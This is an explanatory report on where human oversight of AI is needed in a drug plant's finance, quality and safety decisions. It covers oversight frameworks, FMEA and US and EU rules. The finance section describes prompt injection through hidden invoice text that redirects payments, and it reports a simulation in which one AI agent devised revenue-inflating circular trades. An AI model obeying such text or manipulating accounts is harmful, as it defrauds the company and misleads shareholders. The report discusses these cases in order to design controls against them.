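# Where human oversight of AI decisions is required in manufacturing: finance, quality and safety

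## What decisions does AI take part in at a factory, and what can a person's role be?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in manufacturing is software that learns from data how to classify, predict, draft or act, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Factories use AI to match supplier invoices with orders, find defects in photographs of products, write procedures, and help run machines and chemical processes. Human oversight is the work people do to keep the risks of this software tolerable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity, done only by people whose job is to monitor the system and to intervene when its outputs, or the way a company uses them, could cause harm.

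### An invented plant and its decisions

The examples throughout use an invented plant in an EU country that makes injectable medicines for patients in the EU and the United States. Its owner's shares trade in New York, so both European and American rules apply. Each week the plant fills four batches of 50,000 glass vials. It makes one active ingredient next door, in a process that uses a flammable solvent, and it receives 3,000 supplier invoices a month.

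The financial decisions at the plant are whether to pay an invoice and what value to put on the vials in the warehouse. The company may get back money it paid by mistake, but a wrong stock value in the accounts misleads shareholders.

Quality decisions concern whether a product is fit for patients. They range from accepting one vial to releasing a whole batch. A disposition is the decision to release a product or batch, reject it, rework it or accept it with a known deviation. An escape is a defective vial that passes inspection, and a false reject is a good vial that fails it.

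Safety decisions concern injury, fire and chemical releases. A robot has to stop within a fraction of a second when a technician steps into its cell. Restarting the solvent process after an automatic shutdown can usually wait while people investigate the cause.

A single event can require safety, quality and financial decisions. Suppose a pressure alarm shuts down the solvent process halfway through a run. Whether to restart is a safety decision, whether the half-made ingredient is fit for use is a quality decision, and what it is worth in the month-end accounts is a financial decision. Different people are responsible for each, under different laws. Problems arise when an output meant for one decision also settles another without anyone noticing. For example, if software marks the material "usable", the accounting system may carry it at full value although no one has valued it.

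### Kinds of AI, and why some are easier to test

The camera system over the filling line is a fixed classifier. Its makers trained it on photographs of good and bad vials, and it now sorts each vial into accept or reject without learning further. The plant's demand forecast updates every week with new orders, and the accountants use it to estimate how much stock will expire unsold. A language model drafts cleaning procedures and incident reports by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text. These drafts have no effect until someone uses them. An agent, typically a language model with permission to act in company software, can move money directly by opening an invoice, looking up the order and scheduling the payment.

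Medicines regulators distinguish between these kinds of AI in *Annex 22*, a proposed addition to the EU guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards for making medicines. The European Commission and PIC/S, a co-operation scheme of medicines inspectorates, released the draft for consultation in July 2025. It covers models that are both static, meaning they do not change during use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs give identical outputs. It advises manufacturers not to use any other models, including language models, in applications that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

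That line may move, because the text was still a draft in early November 2026. The European Medicines Agency counted about 1,300 comments on the draft and expected a final text by the end of 2026, according to its meeting notes (EMA, 2026). GMP-Publishing's *Annex 22* reported ahead of a mid-2026 workshop that the agency was also reassessing the exclusion of generative AI after respondents argued for allowing it.

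The regulators prefer fixed, repeatable models because earlier test results still apply to them if conditions stay the same. Suppose engineers at the invented plant show the camera system 500 defective vials that were not used in training, and it rejects 490. Its sensitivity, the share of defective items it catches, is 98% in this test, with a 95% confidence interval from about 96.4% to 98.9%. The software is frozen and treats the same photograph the same way each time, so this estimate will still describe it next month if the vials, camera and lighting stay as they were. Because these may change, PIC/S also wants manufacturers to monitor for changes such as a deteriorating lamp. The demand forecast model, by contrast, is updated every week, so after four updates an earlier test result may not describe the model in use.

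Language models are hard to test because their output varies between runs. Suppose a model omits a rinsing step from one in ten drafts of a procedure, given the same instructions each time. A tester who runs those instructions once has a 90% chance of seeing a correct draft. For a 95% chance of seeing the omission at least once, the tester needs 29 runs for that one set of instructions. Engineers can make many language models more repeatable by having them always pick the most likely next word, but testers still have no single correct text to score a written procedure against.

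*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about software engineering, drawing on interviews with eighteen senior practitioners. Classical safety engineering works in pass-or-fail terms, which do not fit systems that sample their outputs. One interviewee, an architect of driver-assistance systems, works to a target of one failure in 100 million hours, which no one can come close to meeting by reading sample drafts.

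Repeatable does not mean right, of course. A frozen classifier that misses a hairline crack at one angle will miss it every time.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Human in the loop describes an arrangement in which the AI's output takes effect only after a person approves it. At the plant, a cleaning procedure from the language model stays a draft until a member of the quality unit signs it. (The quality unit is the group that US drug manufacturing rules make responsible for approving or rejecting materials, procedures and products.)

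With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. The camera system rejects vials at line speed, and an operator who watches the reject rate can halt the line.

A human in command makes the decision or sets the limits within which the AI may act, and can withdraw the AI from use. The process engineer who decides whether to restart the solvent process is in command of that decision, even when she has a model's reading of the temperatures.

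Authors use the terms for human oversight differently. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) draws on EU guidelines from 2019 and ties the terms to levels of risk, with "on the loop" for low-risk systems, "in the loop" for medium and high risk, and "in command" for ultimate authority over what a system is for. Defining the terms this way assumes in advance which arrangement suits each level of risk. A robot arm swinging towards a technician is a high risk, for example, but nobody can approve a stop in time. It seems better to use the terms to describe who does what, and to argue separately about which arrangement suits which decision. PIC/S uses "human-in-the-loop" for any case where a model gives an input to an operator's decision, which is looser than requiring approval.

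### Before and after the decision

A person can set limits before the AI makes a decision, approve the decision when it is made, or later audit what the AI did. Discussions of approval often leave out setting limits and auditing.

Suppose the finance director of the invented plant lets the agent pay any invoice under €2,000 that matches its order and delivery record, provided the supplier's bank details have not changed for ninety days. Everything else goes to a clerk. By setting this rule, she has decided about many invoices that she will never see. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* recommends setting such limits separately for each class of decision and narrowing them automatically when data quality or production conditions change. The article quotes mainly people from software vendors, who gain when customers give software more authority, but the point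 about conditions doesn't depend on their word. Stopping a machine may be harmless during a planned changeover and ruinous in the middle of a time-sensitive process, so a good limit takes the state of production into account.

*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, an article in Pharmaceutical Online by compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a case that illustrates the value of auditing AI decisions afterwards. A European drug maker used an AI tool to read reports of deviations (departures from approved practice) and propose a risk class for each. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable. A periodic review then sorted several months of results by site and found that one site had never had a deviation rated above medium. That site packaged products, but the model's training data came from a different site, which made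 sterile products. The tool rated reports without words such as "sterile" low or medium, though some deserved a high rating.

This is one consultant's recollection of one client, without figures, but the mechanism is plausible. Approving single items more carefully would probably not have exposed the error, because it lay in the pattern across items. Gaube and colleagues use the term systemic oversight for reviewing results in aggregate and then retraining the model or redesigning the task around it. They distinguish it from real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or halts a single output before it does harm.

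Audits can miss errors, especially rare ones. If the plant's auditors check 100 randomly chosen invoices a month and 2% of the AI agent's payments are wrong, they have about an 87% chance of finding at least one error. If one payment in a thousand is wrong, the chance falls below 10%. By the time auditors find an error, the company has already paid, so auditing alone suits errors that the company can reverse.

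### Legal duty, good practice and measured benefit

People often confuse three separate questions: whether the law requires a person to approve something, whether good practice recommends it, and whether approval improves the result. The answers can differ, as they do for the plant's cleaning procedure.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets drug manufacturing rules as requiring a person to review documents that AI creates. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that, by the agency's account, had told inspectors it used AI to create specifications, procedures and production records. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) reports that the FDA treated the failure to review those documents as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which is in force and binds firms that make drugs for the US market. The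 agency added that an authorised member of the quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent. The letter doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, and no court has yet tested the FDA's interpretation in this case. National Law Review notes that quality staff who may have to answer for violations have little reason to review less, however reliable the tool is.

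Good practice guidance is more detailed but less binding. Under the draft Annex 22, a company that tests a model less because an operator makes the final decision should write the operator's responsibility into the model's intended use, monitor the operator's training and consistency, and keep records. For critical processes, that may mean checking every output. These are still recommendations in an unfinished text, but recommendations can become law. Since 16 July 2026, EU rules for veterinary medicines have made earlier GMP guidance directly applicable law, with "shall" in place of "should", according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*. Those rules don't apply to the invented plant, which makes human medicines.

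Neither source of obligation shows that the signature improves the procedure. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they warn that overseers can miss errors, add new ones, or be held responsible for harm they have no means to prevent. The plant's managers could measure the benefit by putting drafts with known mistakes in the reviewers' queue and counting how many come back corrected. Few companies seem to have such a baseline, but they will need something like it if the draft annex is adopted in its present form. PIC/S wants a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, and a company cannot show that without measuring how well people do the work now.

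### How far manufacturers let AI act alone

Official statistics cover firms' use of AI, but not which decisions it takes part in or what role people have in them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. Manufacturers were below the national average, according to Modern Distribution Management's *Census*. The survey covers 15 business functions, changes to training and workflow, and reasons for not using AI, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026). A firm whose AI agent pays invoices unaided and a firm whose clerks ask a chatbot to word their emails would both count as users.

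The European figures also don't show whether AI replaces a decision-maker or supports one. Eurostat put AI use at 20% of EU enterprises in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). But Eurostat's list of technologies, which EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* reproduces, puts automating workflows and assisting decisions in one category.

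If fewer than 18% of American manufacturing firms use AI in any business function, the share that lets it act without approval must be smaller still. The 18% limit may be slightly too low, because respondents may not count an inspection camera installed ten years ago as AI, and such cameras have long rejected products without a person's approval.

Industry Today's *Agentic AI* reported that 6% of manufacturers surveyed by the Manufacturing Leadership Council in early 2025 were using AI agents and 24% expected to within two years, though these figures are old for such a fast-moving field. Grant Thornton's *Manufacturing insights* (2026) drew on a 2026 survey of 950 respondents across industries. It found that 48% of manufacturers were still only piloting AI, compared with 34% across industries, and that 7% had a tested plan for responding to an AI incident. Grant Thornton is an accounting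 and advisory firm that sells advice on controls, so it has an interest in finding them weak.

The most direct survey evidence on approval concerns software. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that among respondents whose organisations deploy agents, 56% either already let some changes go live on automated checks alone or are building systems to allow it within a year. The figure was 75% a month earlier, but two survey waves a month apart are weak evidence of a trend. "Production" here means live computer systems, and the respondents are not specifically manufacturers.

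## What makes a decision one that a person should take?

Eight features of a decision affect whether a person should take it: how much harm a mistake could do, whether the mistake could be undone, whether anyone would notice it in time, how long there is to respond, how much the case differs from those the AI was tested on, whether the decision depends on facts the AI doesn't have, whether goals conflict, and whether the law requires a particular person to decide. These features often favor different answers. For example, a decision that could kill someone may have to be taken in less than a second, so the severity of a mistake is not enough to determine who should decide.

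### Severity and reversibility

The risk of severe harm is the usual reason for wanting a person to decide. It justifies spending more on getting the decision right, but it favours a person only if they are likely to do better than the alternatives. For example, if a light barrier stops a robot more reliably than an operator does, the risk of a crushed arm is a reason to use the light barrier.

The severity of an error also depends on where in the process it occurs. When the camera at the invented plant accepts a cracked vial, one patient may be harmed. An engineer sets the score at which the camera accepts a vial, and that score affects all 200,000 vials the plant fills in a week, so it deserves far more of a person's attention than any single vial.

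Later audits are enough only for mistakes that the company can reverse, and most decisions become harder to undo over time. A drug plant that wrongly releases a batch can put it back on hold while the vials are still in its warehouse. It can recall them from hospitals with some trouble, but it cannot take back doses that patients have already received.

Opposite actions on the same batch can differ greatly in how easily they are reversed. Placing a batch on hold delays it, but someone can lift the hold the next morning, whereas releasing the batch may be final. The plant could therefore let software place holds automatically but allow only a person to lift them. Deciding separately for each action seems more useful than asking whether to automate dispositions in general.

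### Noticing an error and having time to act

Some errors come to light without a check. If the agent forgets a supplier's invoice, the supplier will complain within weeks. But a payment to a fraudster's account may stay hidden until the real supplier asks for its money, and a patient's infection may never be traced to a hairline crack in a vial. Hidden errors call for a check before the decision takes effect, but a person needs to do the check only if a person could see the error. No inspector can see bacteria in a vial, so a laboratory has to test for them.

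Gaube and colleagues list five conditions that human oversight has to meet. Overseers need the relevant information early enough to use it, and they have to notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and skill to intervene, and a workable intervention has to exist. A clerk who spots a suspicious payment but has no permission to stop it meets the first three conditions but not the fourth.

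All five apply only when a person has time to act. A robot arm moving at 1.5 metres a second reaches a technician's hand 60 centimetres away in 0.4 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to read a prompt and press a button. In such cases, people do their work earlier, by deciding how the machine should respond and testing that it does.

Engineers can sometimes create more time for a decision, as the automatic shutdown of the solvent process does. This works only if the process can be held in a safe state, and some chemical reactions keep heating up after the pumps stop.

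### Novel cases and missing facts

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on infrastructure such as power grids and water supply, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) write that an AI system in a new situation for which it has no adequate rule may fail to act, fall back on a brittle routine, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They are most concerned with "systemic surprise", in which one failure sets off others in ways that no designer modelled.

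They say people can better interpret the context, reconsider what the problem is and improvise, but they don't claim that people handle surprise well. Under stress, people's attention narrows and they misjudge more. Novelty is therefore a good reason to give a decision to someone who has time to think, but a much weaker reason to hand control to an operator during an alarm.

The AI may also give no sign that a case is new, since a classifier can assign a high score to a kind of vial it was not trained on. Staff can prepare for this by listing in advance the changes that suspend the AI's permission to act, such as a new glass supplier or a different lamp. If the invented plant switches from clear to amber glass, people should inspect the vials until the engineers have repeated the camera's sensitivity test.

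Missing facts can lead to a wrong decision even in a familiar case. The invoice agent has the order, the invoice and the delivery record. None of these records that the warehouse manager rang the purchasing office this morning to complain that half the rubber stoppers were the wrong size. The clerk who took the call can stop the payment, but a clerk in another office with only those three documents would probably approve it.

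In a banking example, Kandikatla and Radeljić want a loan officer to consider circumstances such as a recent job change or temporary hardship, but the officer can do this only if they know about them. When the same fact is repeatedly missing, it is usually better to give the software that fact. A "disputed" mark on the delivery record would block the stopper payment without anyone having to remember a phone call.

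### Conflicting goals and legal duties

If engineers make the camera stricter, it lets through fewer defective vials and throws away more good ones. A stricter setting might, for example, catch two more defective vials a week but throw away 1,000 more good ones. No test of the camera can establish whether that is worth doing, because the answer depends on how the company weighs a risk to patients against cost and a possible shortage. Someone accountable has to make that choice, but the head of quality can make it once, as the finance director did with her limit on invoices, and revisit it only in unanticipated cases, such as a national shortage of the medicine.

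Sharma and Pursiainen argue that only people should make strategic trade-offs in a crisis, because these decisions need political, legal and ethical accountability. This argument would hold even if an AI system chose well.

Legal duties are similar in this respect. Under the FDA's interpretation of US drug manufacturing rules, the quality unit would still have to review AI-drafted procedures even if a trial showed that they contained fewer mistakes than those written by staff. The other seven features still matter because they indicate how much work the reviewer should put in.

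### Two schemes that match risk to oversight

Several authors have tried to turn features like these into a rule. Kandikatla and Radeljić's 2025 framework, which adapts earlier guidance on computer models in medicine, uses two ratings. Model influence is how much weight the AI's output carries relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is the potential impact of a wrong decision, which they judge by the severity of the harm, its probability and the chance of detecting the error before it causes harm.

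Users rate each factor as low, medium or high and read the overall risk from a three-by-three grid. If both ratings are high, the overall risk is high and calls for a human in command, with the AI only supporting the decision. Medium to medium-high risk calls for a human in the loop, and low to medium risk calls for a human on the loop.

Rating the AI's influence is sensible, since the plant's demand forecast can do less damage if the accountants also have sales contracts and last year's figures. But influence depends partly on the oversight arrangement that the grid is supposed to select, because the AI's influence falls once a person with other evidence takes the decision. The ranges for approval and monitoring also overlap, as both include medium risk.

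The framework goes most clearly wrong on collision avoidance in autonomous vehicles. Because the manoeuvre is safety-critical, Kandikatla and Radeljić want a person to confirm it or hold strict authority over it. An alert driver might need a second and a half to notice a request and confirm it, and at 50 km/h a car covers about 21 metres in that time. The car would hit a pedestrian 15 metres ahead before the driver had confirmed that it should brake. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that human review can cause delays in emergencies, but neither of their ratings includes time, so the grid assigns dangerous decisions to people even when they can't respond in time.

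Their manufacturing example has a related fault. They want a person to approve or take decisions to shut down production, because of the operational consequences. This is reasonable if software proposes to stop the filling line for a week of maintenance, but dangerous if pressure is rising in the solvent process and the shutdown has to wait for a person's approval.

Even without time pressure, the scheme doesn't always place a decision in a single category. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe credit approval as having a human in the loop in one passage and as being under human command in another. In the second passage, a loan officer reviews the AI's recommendation and approves or overrides it. The only clear difference from having a human in the loop is that the officer can also suspend the AI.

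Sharma and Pursiainen do include time. Their 2026 proposal has four modes of oversight:

- Full automation is for routine operation and for actions where people are physically too slow, such as balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds. Engineers must first have assured safety through the design.
- A human on the loop supervises steady operation and predictive maintenance, and can take over if the AI misreads a physical anomaly.
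- A human in the loop approves high-consequence actions, such as reconfiguring a network to restore service.
- A human in command sets goals, safety limits and the thresholds for escalation, especially in a crisis.

They expect one installation to combine several modes or switch between them, which suits a chemical process that needs to shut down automatically but restart only after careful thought.

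The proposal is less convincing when it assigns modes to sectors. For transport, it recommends a human in the loop or in command "in emergencies and high-consequence decisions". This may refer to the response after an accident, when people have time to decide. But emergency braking is also a response to an emergency, and by the proposal's own criterion of human speed it should be fully automated. Because a single sector, or even a single vehicle, involves decisions on very different timescales, it makes more sense to classify each decision separately.

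Both schemes are proposals that their authors illustrate with examples. Neither paper tests whether organisations that follow its scheme make fewer harmful errors.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Manufacturers already use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to combine severity, probability and detectability. A team lists the ways each step of a process can go wrong, with the causes and effects, and scores each one. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces the concept to a 1949 US military standard and credits Ford with bringing it to car making in the 1970s.

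The team gives each failure three ratings from 1 to 10. A severity rating of 10 can mean danger to a person without warning, and 1 can mean an effect that nobody notices. Car makers' suppliers consider effects on their own plant, the plant they ship to and the end user, according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023). Occurrence rates how often the cause arises. Detection rates how likely existing checks are to miss the failure, from 1 if they will almost certainly catch it to 10 if none will. The team multiplies the three ratings to get the risk priority number, which ranges from 1 to 1,000, and deals with the highest numbers first.

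On the invented plant's labelling line, a vial may get the label of a different medicine. This could kill a patient, but it seldom happens, and a scanner reads every label. A label may also go on crooked, which happens more often and mostly annoys customers.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Crooked label | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 |

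The crooked label ranks above the defect that could kill someone because the ratings only put things in order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily two and a half times as bad. On the occurrence scale in the older American car industry manuals, as Quality Digest (2020) describes them, a rating of 10 meant that the failure was at least 50% likely, and a rating of 1 meant no more than one failure in 1.5 million opportunities. The probability therefore varies by a factor of 750,000 while the rating varies by a factor of ten.

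The older method guarded against this. Quality Digest notes that failures with a severity of 9 or 10 fell in a "legal zone" that needed attention whatever the product of the ratings, so a careful team would still have looked at the wrong label. The danger is greater where people rely on the product alone. Some customers require their suppliers to act on every failure that scores above a threshold, which Barsalou advises against. With a threshold of 50, the plant would have to fix the crooked labels but not the wrong ones.

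### How action priority changes the ranking

In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a North American industry body, and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaces the risk priority number with "action priority" tables (AIAG, 2019). SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another FMEA standard, also introduced the method. The team looks up its three ratings in a table instead of multiplying them. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. If the result is High, the team must improve its controls or document why they are adequate. If it is Medium, the team should do one or the other, and if it is Low, the team may choose to act.

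This separates some failures that get the same score when their ratings are multiplied. In Barsalou's example, ratings of 10, 6 and 2 and ratings of 2, 6 and 10 both multiply to 120, but the first failure threatens life and gets High, while the second is barely noticeable and gets Low. Barsalou also simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings. Acting on every High and Medium result required as many improvements as acting on every risk priority number of 100 or more, while acting only on High required fewer.

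The new method only half solves the labelling problem. Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)* reproduces the full table, which rates both the wrong label and the crooked label Low. The method no longer puts the crooked label first, but it still doesn't prioritise the wrong label, which could kill someone.

This is because action priority ranks the need for further action. VDA QMC's *FMEA Alignment VDA and AIAG* (2018), a set of slides on the draft method, states this explicitly. If the scanner works and mix-ups are rare, the plant may have little left to improve, however severe a mix-up would be. The slides recommend that managers review, at a minimum, failures with a severity of 9 or 10 and a High or Medium priority, so the wrong label would fall outside that minimum. It would be safer for the plant to keep the old rule and have a named person review every failure with a severity of 9 or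 10, whatever its priority.

The handbook also gives inspection by a person a detection rating no better than 6, according to Quality Digest. If the plant replaced its label scanner with an inspector, the wrong label's detection rating would worsen from 2 to at least 6, and its priority would rise from Low to Medium. The handbook covers product inspection, but a person who approves an AI's output does much the same job, and it would be odd to assume that she does it better.

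Quality Digest illustrates the alternative with a case from the Japanese engineer Shigeo Shingo. Workers had to seat a metal part firmly against three surfaces before drilling it, and when they didn't, the holes ended up in the wrong place. Engineers wired the three surfaces into a circuit so that the drill would not start unless the part touched all of them. The change cost about $25 in 1980s money, and Shingo reported that the mounting errors disappeared.

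FMEA can partly account for novelty. The 2018 draft tables gave the worst occurrence rating, 10, to a new process without experience, and a team could do the same for an AI model in untested conditions. That rating would move the wrong label from Low to High. But the method has no rating for time to respond, missing facts, conflicting goals or legal duties, and Barsalou notes that it doesn't consider failures caused by a combination of events. It is more useful for identifying which controls need work than for determining who should decide.

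### Four classes of decision

Since the features conflict, the order in which a manufacturer considers them matters, and it makes sense to begin with time. If severe harm would come before a person could respond, an automatic safeguard has to act, and people design and test it. If there is time, the next question is whether the law requires a person to decide or approve. Novelty, missing facts and unsettled trade-offs come next, and any of them is a reason for a person to take the decision from the start. If none of them applies, severity, reversibility and detectability determine whether someone should approve each output or whether limits and later audits are enough.

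A defective vial that passes inspection could cause severe, irreversible harm, which favours having a person approve each vial. But checking 200,000 vials a week at ten seconds each would take about 556 hours, and the inspectors might miss more defects than the camera does. If tests show that they would, it is better for the camera to sort the vials within limits that people set, and for a person to decide whether to release the batch.

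One pressure alarm in the solvent process can involve all four classes. An automatic safeguard shuts the process down. Software then places the half-made ingredient on hold, within limits that the plant's managers set. The process engineer decides whether to restart, and the quality unit approves the incident report that a language model drafted.

| Class | Features that put a decision there | Examples at the invented plant |
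|---|---|---|
| A person decides | There is time to think, and the case is novel, goals conflict in a way that no existing rule settles, or the person has facts that the AI lacks. The law may also require it. | Restarting the solvent process after an unexplained shutdown; choosing how strict the camera should be |
| A person approves | An error would be severe, hard to undo or likely to stay hidden, and a reviewer has the time and information to find it. The law may also require approval. | Adopting a cleaning procedure that a language model drafted; lifting a hold on a batch |
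| AI acts within limits | Cases resemble those in the tests. Errors are small or reversible and come to light, or tests show that the AI makes fewer of them than people do. | Paying a matched invoice under €2,000; placing a batch on hold; sorting vials |
| An automatic safeguard acts | Severe harm would come before a person could respond, and engineers can specify and test the right action in advance. | Stopping the robot when a technician enters its cell; shutting down the solvent process when pressure rises |

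## Which financial decisions need a person's approval?

A person should approve invoices that fail a check, changes to a supplier's bank details or to the AI's limits, and the estimates that go into the accounts, such as the value of unsold stock. Most supplier payments don't need individual approval, and US financial control law doesn't require it.

### From order to payment

Suppose a buyer at the invented plant orders 50,000 rubber stoppers at three cents each. The warehouse counts and records the delivery. The supplier sends an invoice for €1,500, and software reads the quantity, price and bank account from it. It then compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record, a check accountants call three-way matching. If all three agree, the accounting system posts the invoice (records the cost and the debt in the ledger), and the plant pays on the due date.

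AI can take part in every step after the delivery. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) includes a catalogue of finance agents. Some resolve differences between invoices and goods received, others propose matches for open ledger entries, and others prepare accruals, which are costs a company has incurred but not yet recorded from an invoice. According to the catalogue, one matching agent cut manual effort by 80%, but that figure doesn't measure errors.

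Companies don't need AI to compare two numbers, because ordinary software does it the same way every time. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), from COSO, an American body that publishes a widely used internal control framework, advises companies to consider such simpler tools first. AI is more useful for reading invoices in hundreds of layouts and for working out why figures disagree, for example because the supplier bills by the box and the plant orders by the piece.

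AI that reads documents usually gives each field a confidence score, and a clerk checks any field that scores below a threshold set by the company. The score is not an accuracy rate. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) reports a test in which the model found nearly all the values it was looking for and read nearly all of them correctly, yet its average score was 0.781. As an accuracy rate, that would mean more than a fifth of the fields were wrong. Other models may give high scores to wrong readings.

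The plant therefore has to test a threshold on its own invoices. Suppose clerks recheck 300 invoices that scored above the proposed threshold and find no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. If all 3,000 monthly invoices scored that high, up to 30 a month could be wrong.

### Segregation of duties when an agent does the work

Segregation of duties means dividing a transaction among people so that no single person can both commit and conceal an error or fraud. If the plant's buyer could also record deliveries, he could order stoppers from a friend's company, record a delivery that never came and have the plant pay for it. For the same reason, the clerk who approves invoices should not be able to change bank details.

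An agent that reads, matches, posts and pays invoices combines duties that the company had divided. This is a problem even if the agent has no tendency to cheat. A fraudster could hide text in an invoice that instructs the agent to use a different bank account (prompt injection). If the agent has permission for every step, there may be no other check before the payment. An employee who can edit the agent's instructions can also use all its permissions.

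*AccountAgent* (2026), a design for an AI accounting assistant, uses access rights so that no single role can both record and approve a transaction. This is safer than telling the model not to approve its own entries, because the restriction holds even when the model misreads its instructions. The plant's agent could likewise have permission to pay suppliers but not to change their bank details. A clerk would confirm any change by calling the supplier on a number already on file.

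The AI's settings need the same division of duties. COSO recommends that whoever configures the AI should not also approve or review its outputs. A clerk who can raise the permitted price difference from €250 to €2,500 can let an overcharge through without handling the invoice.

A second AI agent may not be a reliable replacement for the second person. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), by researchers at Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, six agents ran a simulated coffee supply chain for 90 days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades that would inflate revenue or profit. The trades could go ahead only if the other agent agreed, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused them. The result suggests that a second agent is a useful check only if it would refuse what the first one proposes, although these agents were trading partners in a simulation, not approvers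 inside a company. Two copies of the same model may share the same weakness.

### Why limits have to be cumulative

Invoices often differ slightly from orders because of freight or rounding, so companies allow a tolerance. Suppose the plant's agent pays any invoice that is no more than €250 over its order. One supplier sends 40 invoices in a month, each €240 over. The agent pays them all, and the plant overpays by €9,600 without anyone noticing, which at that rate comes to €115,200 over a year.

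Having a clerk approve each invoice might not help, because the plant's policy allows a single difference of €240. The monthly audit of 100 random invoices has about a 74% chance of including at least one of the 40 invoices, but the auditor would also find the difference within the tolerance.

The plant also needs a limit on the total. Suppose the agent must hold any invoice that would take a supplier's excess for the month above €1,000. Four invoices pass with a combined excess of €960, and the fifth goes to a clerk because it would bring the total to €1,200. The clerk can then look for a pattern across all five, since honest mistakes should sometimes favour the customer. If overcharges and undercharges were equally likely, the chance of ten overcharges in a row would be about one in a thousand.

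A dishonest supplier could spread the overcharges across several company names, so the plant also needs a total for all suppliers. That total would also reveal a fault in the AI, such as an update that makes it misread freight charges by €15 on hundreds of invoices. A supplier can get around the €2,000 payment limit by splitting a €9,000 purchase into five invoices of €1,800, so the agent should add up invoices for the same order before it applies the limit.

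### What US law requires

Section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 is in force in the United States. It binds companies whose securities are registered under the Act or that have to file reports under it, so it binds the invented plant's owner. As the SEC's *Recordkeeping and Internal Controls Provisions* sets out, these companies must keep books that accurately reflect their transactions "in reasonable detail". (The SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the Act.) They must also maintain accounting controls that give "reasonable assurances" on four points, which the U.S. Code's *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act 15 USC 78m* (2020) lists:

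- Transactions take place "in accordance with management's general or specific authorization".
- The records are good enough to prepare proper accounts and keep track of assets.
- People have access to assets only as management has authorised.
- The company compares its records with the assets that actually exist, at reasonable intervals, and deals with any differences.

A specific authorization covers a single transaction, such as the purchase of a new filling line. A general authorization, such as the finance director's rule on matched invoices under €2,000, covers a class of transactions. The Act defines reasonable assurance as the degree that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs. These provisions do not imply that a person must sign every payment.

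The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, also in force, holds particular people responsible for the accounts and controls of companies that file reports with the SEC. Section 302 (15 U.S.C. § 7241) requires the principal executive and financial officers to certify each annual and quarterly report, including that they have reviewed it and are responsible for the company's internal controls. Section 404 (15 U.S.C. § 7262) covers internal control over financial reporting, the procedures that give reasonable assurance that a company's accounts are reliable. Management must assess each year whether these controls are effective. The company's auditor must then give an opinion on the assessment, although smaller companies are exempt from the auditor requirement.

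These texts suggest that the law requires accountable people and working controls, but not a person's approval of every transaction. A general authorisation covers only transactions that meet its conditions, so a company needs a way to check whether they are met. JD Supra describes an SEC order against a company whose board had authorised share buybacks only through trading plans that complied with a particular SEC rule. The SEC found that the company had violated the accounting controls provision because it had no reasonably designed procedure for analysing whether certain clauses in its plans met that rule. By analogy, if the finance director allows automatic payment only when bank details have been unchanged for ninety days, the plant needs a control that checks when the details last changed.

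Lawyers disagree about how much the provision covers. The law firm Mayer Brown (2017) argued that it covers only accounting controls, because it uses the terms "accounts", "transactions" and "assets". Financier Worldwide's *The SEC’s ‘Swiss Army statute’* also finds little support in the statute, its history or the case law for the SEC's broader reading. The dispute hardly affects the invoice agent, because a payment is a transaction on any reading, but it could matter more for software that ranks suppliers.

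Neither Act mentions AI or specifies how vague a general authorization may be. A rule with an amount, a matching test and a list of exceptions is recognisably management's decision. A company would struggle to show that payments followed management's authorization if it had told the model to "pay whatever looks reasonable", because that instruction leaves the policy to the model.

The United Kingdom places more weight on a declaration by the whole board. Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, which the Financial Reporting Council revised in 2024, a board should declare in the annual report whether the company's material controls were effective at the balance sheet date. The provision covers operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones, and applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026. The Code applies to companies in the London market's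 main listing category, but they may depart from the provision if they explain why. The provision doesn't require an auditor to attest to the declaration or a person to approve each transaction.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

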